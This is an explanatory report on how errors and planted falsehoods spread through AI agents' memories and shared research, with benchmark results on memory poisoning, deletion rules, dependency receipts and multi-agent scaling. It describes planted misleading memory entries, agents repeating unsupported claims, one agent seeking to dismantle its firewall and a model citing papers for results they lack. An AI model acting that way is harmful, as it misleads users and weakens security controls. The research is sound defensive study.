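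Developers can keep sources independent by limiting searches to a trusted collection that agents can read but not edit, such as official company filings. They can also record each page's provenance, meaning who wrote it and what it relies on. Search software could then leave out the agents' own pages, or count all articles repeating one promoter's claim as a single source. Provenance records fail when an outsider repeats an agent's claim without citing it, because the copy looks independent.

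The main drawback is that agents can't use true claims that have no source. These make up 40% of true claims in the example, and in practice they would include much of what agents know about their own recent work. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) treats such claims as unknown rather than false. For recent work, the best source is often the original email or tool output. For example, Heifer International's email would have shown that the organization had never validated the agents' benefits screener.

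*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories mixed sound advice with planted, subtly misleading entries, such as ones that left out a warning. The 108 test cases covered subjects such as health and finance. After each of three rounds, the software added the agent's answer to its memory. In some runs, the agent could search the web and use a tool to rewrite misleading memories. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe or misleading answers.

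| Set-up | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.3% | 32.3% | 21.2% |
| Memory | 67% | 55% | 55% |
| Memory and a prompt to evaluate it critically | 46% | 33% | 32% |
| Memory, web search and rewriting tool | 19% | 13% | 14% |
| The same tools, with users who praise risky advice | 19% | 23% | 30% |

The agent did better with both tools than with no memory at all, so the search probably supplied new knowledge as well as exposing bad entries. The researchers didn't test the tools separately.

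In a second set of tests, agents used software such as email and had the rewriting tool but no web search. The tool helped Gemini less there, lowering its first-round unsafe rate from 74.7% to 54.2%. But bad memories may not have been the main problem in these tests, since two Qwen models behaved unsafely in 77% to 78% of first-round cases with or without a memory.

### What to store

Agents often store records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, including its mistakes. If the agent then stores the new output, the mistake can spread to later tasks.

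The researchers compared four storage rules using three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 records. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, with the final number of records in brackets.

| What the software adds | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
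|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| What matches the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was especially large for the first two agents. To test whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the outputs in the retrieved driving records with correct ones. Performance improved, and the improvement grew over time when the agent stored everything.

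The last rule simulates a careful human reviewer, but it relies on correct answers that nobody has in advance in ordinary work. Approval by a language model is a more realistic test, and its results were mixed. In the health-records task, the model approved 1,781 new memory records although the agent got only about 750 tasks right, so more than half of the approved records must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as with its original memory. In the driving task, adding model-approved records worked worse than adding none, perhaps because the original records there were all correct.

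### Which memories to delete

A memory can't grow forever, so software also needs rules for deleting entries. Every common rule can delete something true or keep something false, as these examples show:

| Delete entries that | True memory it could delete | False memory it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| are old | A door code from last year that still works | This morning's mistaken note that a form works |
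| agents seldom use | A Twitter account that an agent rarely needs | Heifer's "validation", which agents repeated in each email |
| led to poor results | A correct address whose owner didn't reply | A risky health tip that users praise |
| conflict with newer ones | "There is no contact list", after an agent announces one | "The library passed its check", after someone revokes its signing key |

Deleting an agent's oldest memories barely reduces the number of tasks it solves. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5 mini on simulated household tasks. An agent that kept only its newest 50 memories solved an average of 96 out of 100 tasks, compared with 97.5 for one that kept everything and 86 for one without memory.

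Reddy then followed each real memory with three made-up records of failed attempts at the same task. For the agent that deleted memories by age, the share of retrieved memories that were useful fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. For the agent that deleted nothing, it fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. For the agent that used a scoring method that took failures into account, it barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%. All three agents still solved 94 to 97 tasks, so the useless memories did little harm. The test was easy for the scoring method because the software had recorded the planted attempts as failures, whereas a false claim in an agent's memory has no such label.

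Xiong and colleagues tested two other rules for deleting records. One deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved during a set period. The other deletes records that the agent has used several times with poor results on average. The same evaluator decided what to store and judged the later results.

| Evaluator and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
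| Known answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Known answers, low use | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Known answers, poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model, low use | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Language model, poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deleting rarely used records removed 60% to 85% of the records and lowered success by at most 1.5 percentage points. It is therefore a good way to save space but does little to remove errors. Deleting records based on their results improved all three agents when the evaluator knew the answers. With a language model as evaluator, this method lowered the network agent's success by almost eight percentage points, because the evaluator sometimes misjudged results and deleted useful records.

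Using both rules left the smallest memories in most cases. With known answers, the health agent did best with 248 records (42.9%). The paper's formula would delete only records that meet both conditions, but that would have left larger memories, so the software must have deleted records that met either one.

Biased feedback can cause a rule based on results to keep bad advice, even if the software records the feedback accurately. In MemEvoBench, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, so a rule that relied on their ratings would keep the shortcuts.

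To delete contradicted entries, software must detect that two entries conflict. *TRACE* (2026) divides this into two steps. A scanner lists many entries that a new observation might invalidate, and a verifier then checks each one against the observation. For example, a conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination. The second step takes more computation but prevents the software from deleting everything on the same topic.

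Marking an entry as withdrawn is often safer than erasing it. *PACMI* (2026) notes that an outdated record can still be the right answer to a question about the past. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making deletions reversible where possible, which would also help if a correction turns out to be wrong.

### Why deleting the original claim isn't enough

Agents draw conclusions from a claim and store them separately, so deleting the claim leaves the conclusions in place. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured this with a database that Claude Sonnet built from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of which came from retracted papers. The database contained facts from the abstracts, links inferred from those facts, and summaries.

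At first, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item that the model would not have produced without the retracted papers. Deleting only the facts taken directly from those papers reduced this to 28.0%. The remaining contamination came from conclusions that didn't mention the papers.

Choudhary's remedy is a dependency record, or "receipt", which the model writes when it creates an item. The receipt lists one or more sets of evidence, each of which should be enough to support the item. If S₁, S₂, … are these sets and D is the evidence that someone has withdrawn, the item survives if

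Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for at least one i,

meaning that at least one set contains nothing withdrawn. Suppose agents conclude that they can invite 100 people, and the receipt lists {contact list, email account} and {sign-up sheet, email account}. If the contact list turns out not to exist, the second set still supports the conclusion. If the agents lose the email account, neither set does, and the software withdraws the conclusion.

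Following the receipts reduced the share of contaminated searches to 0.8%. Deleting every summary that relied on withdrawn evidence, whatever its receipt listed, reduced it to 0.4%. The cleanup took at most 21 milliseconds and needed no further model calls. The receipts made up about a quarter of the text the model generated while building the database, and listing alternative sets of evidence added about 10% to its size.

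An even simpler policy, deleting everything that relied on any withdrawn evidence, removed all the contamination but reduced the share of valid results that searches returned by up to 1.6 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from recording dependencies, while the alternative sets mainly prevent the deletion of conclusions that still have support.

The receipts for summaries were wrong about two-thirds of the time, nearly always because they kept a summary that should have been removed. The model had listed evidence for individual sentences, but the software treated the evidence for any one sentence as enough to support the whole summary. When each sentence had its own receipt, 88% to 100% of the receipts were right. These figures depend on asking a model whether it would still reach the same conclusion, so they can miss cases where the model relies on its training instead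 of the remaining papers.

Rebuilding the database without the retracted papers would also remove their influence, but it would change many other items. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, whereas removing the retracted papers alone changed 6,248.

### When a true record becomes misleading

A stored conclusion can also become false because the world changes, even if no agent makes a mistake. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that check items such as software libraries and research datasets before publishing them. In one example, a library passed because everything it relied on was valid, including a signing key. Much later, a user mentioned that the key was no longer valid. The user didn't name the library, so when the agent looked it up, it found only the old result.

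The researchers' system, Tether, records what each result depends on. If a dependency later fails, Tether shows the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. The table shows how often agents published items that should have failed because of a dependency.

| Memory | Bad items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
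| Separate facts, with all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Facts with dependencies (Tether) | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Checking for contradictions would have missed many of these cases, because a statement about a key doesn't contradict one about a library. Graphiti, a memory system designed to retire contradicted facts, retired only 90 of 184 passing records even when the same item had later failed.

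Tether works only if it records the dependencies. When users mentioned a dependency in one session and the check took place in another, agents published 9.4% to 22.1% of the bad items. In that test, agents published one of 370 bad items when the record was complete and 40 of 81 when it was missing a link. Wang and colleagues advise agents with incomplete records to check everything if publishing even one bad item would be unacceptable.

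*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports results that seem more encouraging for incomplete records. Its model recorded only about half of the formal dependencies but still identified 95% to 100% of the stored conclusions that had become outdated. The results probably differ from Wang's because conclusions depended on their premises in different ways. A conclusion that needs only A or B can survive the loss of A, so a missing link to A may not matter. In Wang's tests, an item passed only if everything it relied on passed, so any missing link could change the result.

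Telling a model that some evidence no longer counts is less reliable than having software follow a dependency record. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew candidate B's priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched to that candidate 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they chose B only 46.7% of the time. Some models seem to have excluded B altogether.

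Reasoning before answering raised the second figure to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence added 8.6 percentage points on this task, but only 3.2 on average across four tasks. These were fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Still, a correction can make a model abandon a conclusion that other evidence supports.

### Resetting a memory

A reset deletes an agent's whole memory or restores an earlier copy, so nobody has to work out which entries are false. Xiong's first storage rule had the same effect as restoring the original records after every task. On health records, it scored 16.9%, compared with 13.0% for storing everything and 38.9% for storing only correct work. In Reddy's tests on 50 new tasks, agents without memory solved 39, while agents with memory solved 47 to 49.

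Resetting agents' memories also leaves the shared environment unchanged. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, false articles found through search were enough on their own to convince most agents, so a reset would have achieved little unless someone also removed or refuted the articles.

### Memory repairs in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have tried several of these remedies, though not in controlled experiments. Binksmith describes a history search in which an agent asks about a range of dates and another AI answers from the full chat transcript. This can recover a caveat that a summary left out. But the transcript is the agents' own record, so the search could confirm that o3 announced a contact list but not that the list existed.

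The Village also sets a minimum length for rewritten memories so that agents don't forget too much at once. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a model-written account of one day in May, reports that the minimum was about 7,500 characters. The minimum could also make it harder for an agent to clear out a memory that is mostly wrong.

The agents spent that day redesigning their memories. Many kept a short core of notes and moved the rest to an external archive. Claude Opus 4.7 had sent duplicate feedback even though its memory contained a rule to check for earlier messages, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to block duplicate messages. The redesign took time from the agents' other work, and the account does not show whether they later made fewer mistakes.

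AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, from July 2026, describes how agents corrected a single false belief in nine minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that an adversary was operating through its computer, and Gemini wanted to dismantle its firewall. The organisers asked the other agents to help, and those agents told Gemini that it might be wrong, suggested a break and urged it to leave the firewall alone. Gemini followed their advice and found that everything worked.

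Gemini's memory still contained the correction at the end of the day and a week later. It probably helped that Gemini could see its computer working, which gave it evidence beyond what the other agents told it. Their agreement alone would have been weak evidence, since agents in the Village agreed just as readily about the supposed pressure campaign in August.

After the correction, Gemini began to accept the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them. It now blamed its mistakes on bugs instead of falsely blaming an adversary, although according to the account it was still mostly misclicking.

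## Whether errors limit the useful number of parallel AI researchers

The AI Village has a few dozen agents, but an AI company could run thousands of copies of a model to do its own research. Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how much these copies could achieve together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would choose an all-AI research staff over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a company could expand its staff by buying more computing power.

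### The parallel-research exponent

Growth models don't usually assume that 1,000 researchers achieve 1,000 times as much as one. They often set effective research effort equal to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is an exponent below one:

| Researchers | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 501 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 3,162 | 31,623 |

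The exponent can determine whether AI research speeds up or slows down over time. Let A be the level of AI technology, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = c × N^λ × A^φ,

where c is a constant and φ describes how much existing technology helps with further discoveries. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1). Progress then accelerates if λ + φ is above one. With φ = 0.4, for example, growth speeds up if λ is 0.7 and slows down if λ is 0.5. The equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could slow progress in either case.

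### Duplication, coordination and error

Duplication lowers λ even when every result is correct. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that one of these problems was nearly identical to one from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Researchers also have to spend effort dividing up the work and combining their results, and errors waste the work of anyone who builds on them.

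Errors lower the exponent λ only if the wasted share of the work rises with the number of researchers. If 20% is wasted at every group size, effective effort is 0.8 × N^λ, and λ hasn't changed. If the useful share instead fell from 90% with 10 researchers to 57% with 1,000, λ would be about 0.1 lower.

No study appears to have measured how much of the shortfall comes from errors, so the values of λ in forecasts combine all these causes.

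### An illustrative model of contamination

A simple model shows when false results could take over a body of research. Suppose researchers reuse each accepted false result k times. Each reuse spoils the new result with probability a, and a check catches a spoiled result with probability d. One accepted false result then leads to an average of

R = k × a × (1 − d)

more, so contamination grows if R is above one. With k = 4 and a = 0.5, R is 1.2 if checks catch 40% of spoiled results and 0.8 if they catch 60%. When R is 0.8, one false result eventually becomes 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, counting the original. When R is 1.2, it becomes about 32 after ten rounds of reuse, and the number keeps growing.

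The number of researchers doesn't appear in this formula, and it needn't affect k. If each new result relies on four earlier ones and output is steady, later work reuses each result four times on average, whether there are 10 researchers or 10,000. Some results, such as a widely used dataset, will have a much higher k.

More researchers can lower d, though, if checking doesn't keep up. Suppose each researcher produces five results a week, reviewers can check 1,000 a week, and a check catches 80% of spoiled results. If the group also accepts results that nobody has checked, the model gives:

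| Researchers | Results per week | Share checked | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 320 | 1,600 | 63% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 50% | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 0.16 | 1.7 |

The group could instead use only checked results. R would stay at 0.4, but the group could accept at most 1,000 results a week, and the 201st researcher would add only a wider choice of what to check. Using agents as reviewers would raise this limit, but agents running on the same model may miss the same errors.

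The model treats all results alike and never removes a false result once the group has accepted it. In practice, researchers sometimes discover an error when work that depends on it fails. A dependency record like Choudhary's could then help them find and withdraw the other results that relied on the error.

### Where extra agents stopped helping

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of team size and structure. It compares single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (A different Kim and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake.)

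In an independent team, agents work separately and the software joins their answers without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralized team debate one another, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct discussion between agents. The teams usually had three agents besides any orchestrator, and each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

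| Task | Success of a single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
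| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The team columns show changes relative to a single agent's success rate. Teams did well on financial questions because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. The planning tasks were hard to divide. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. In a centralized team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. The extra agents used up the shared budget, so the team could do worse even if no agent accepted a false claim.

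Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the result that passes their strictest statistical test is only that success is higher on tasks where single agents do well. In the same test, the effect that would show extra agents helping less on those tasks has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. However, the 45% threshold correctly predicted most results on the software and command-line tasks.

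The researchers also tested two Gemini models with one to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralized teams gained little beyond five agents, and decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size than with Flash. Across team structures, the total number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. The researchers infer from this that each agent has too little room to reason in teams of more than three or four.

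That limit depends on the fixed budget. A company that adds AI researchers would normally buy more computing power for them, so the study doesn't show that a tenth researcher is useless.

### Why one study reports both 4.6% and 17.2

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by 4.4. They also report a different measure, the rate of factual errors, which independent teams raised by only 4.6%.

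| Structure | Success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Trace-level" error factor | Contradictions | Omitted context | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 12–19% | 16–25% | not applicable |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
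| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | not given | not given | 12.4% |

The 4.6% compares factual error rates. The 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor, an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent fails 53% of the time, and 17 times that would exceed 100%. The third column gives the ratio of failure rates, calculated from the success rates, and the differences are small. The paper gives a somewhat higher range for this ratio, 1.1 to 1.3.

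Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and the paper reports no coordination failures in them. Their agents also never read one another's messages, so errors couldn't spread between them. The 4.6% figure is therefore a better guide to how often these teams get facts wrong. In the other structures, where agents or an orchestrator checked the work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%.

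The study also comes closest to separating losses caused by errors from losses with other causes. In a regression that included overhead, efficiency and other measures of coordination, the trace-level error factor had no significant effect (p = 0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that overhead and efficiency better explain the differences between structures. But each of the five measures has only one value per structure, and five structures are too few to separate all five effects. High error factors did seem to do more harm on tasks that single agents already did well (p = 0.022), but this effect isn't significant after correcting for multiple tests. The regression therefore can't show what share of the losses comes from errors.

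In web research tests that also covered three newer models, the best team raised success from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Independent teams, which have no checks, still did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models, so their weakness may depend on the model. All three models are now well behind the best available.

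### Swarms of up to 80 agents

Anthropic tested larger groups and newer models in August 2026. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those parts, and excluding them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws.

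This is nearly the best case for parallel work. One agent's missed flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search, so k is close to zero in the contamination model.

The other experiment required agents to build on shared work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a web-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the agents merged into the main version, and code sharing (how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents).

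| Model | Merging | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Fell steeply as groups grew | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | Very low, since agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. When changes conflicted, the agents often abandoned them. This coordination failure wastes work even if all the code is correct.

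Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by hardly working together. When agents keep to their own files, errors probably also spread less, because k is lower, but the agents gain less from one another's work. Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still merged most of their changes.

None of the groups made a good game. The games ran at speeds that didn't suit humans and had confusing interfaces. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents can combine their code, but not that the result is good. The experiment included no count of errors, so it can't show whether errors would have limited a group that coordinated well.

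### Work that a machine can check

Errors should slow research only a little where checking is easy and reliable. Formal mathematics is the clearest example. Mathematicians and AI agents can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to read the whole proof to know it is valid.

For such proofs, d is close to one, so R stays close to zero no matter how often agents reuse a result. Checking capacity also limits the work much less, because a company can add computers more easily than expert reviewers. Humans still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

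Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check. In Aletheia, one part writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a third part revises it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. On 30 olympiad-level problems, the agent returned 29 solutions with an accuracy of 98.3%. It declined to answer more than 40% of PhD-level exercises, which kept many errors out, but just under 18% of the answers it returned were still wrong.

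Better tools can also make the remaining errors harder to spot. After Feng and colleagues trained the underlying model to search the web, it invented far fewer papers but still cited real ones for results they didn't contain. A reader can catch an invented paper with a quick search, but must read a real paper to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

Software and much of machine learning fall between these cases. Tests can show whether a program runs and how fast, though they can miss faults their authors didn't anticipate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research, including software and machine learning, but that these skills are also becoming harder to measure.

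METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that errors haven't yet stopped AI from speeding up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models.

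METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI automates AI research, may be less than a year away.

But we can't infer λ from the estimate, because a company can speed up by having more AI researchers or by having better ones, and only gains from having more of them show how well they work in parallel. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where errors should do the least damage. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily separate these effects.

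### Work that is hard to check

Errors could limit the useful number of parallel AI researchers much more where only experts can judge a result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they would make poor reviewers of some open-ended work.

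Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

These results show that agents do poorly on open-ended research, but not that their errors spread. An evaluation can be useless without containing a false claim, and the reviewers caught the bad papers before anyone relied on them. But the reviewers had to read each paper to reject it. If agents wrote thousands of papers a week, reviewers would have to leave most unread or accept some without a proper check.

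Other sciences face a similar shortage of checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation a new bottleneck in science and names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Feng and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, only a few experts can properly judge whether a typical research result is new and significant.

Unchecked ideas can pile up without contaminating other work, because a scientist who leaves a hypothesis untested isn't necessarily relying on it. If researchers use only checked results, errors limit how many researchers are useful even if few false results get through, because everyone has to wait for checks.

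Some AI research is easier to check than the rest. A program can measure whether new code trains a model faster, but it is harder to tell whether a method that helps small models will also help large ones, or whether a new safety evaluation measures the right thing. An error in a widely used evaluation would be especially harmful, because many later experiments would depend on it and their results could still look normal. A company might therefore have useful work for thousands of agents that optimise code, while its experts struggle to check research proposals from a few dozen.
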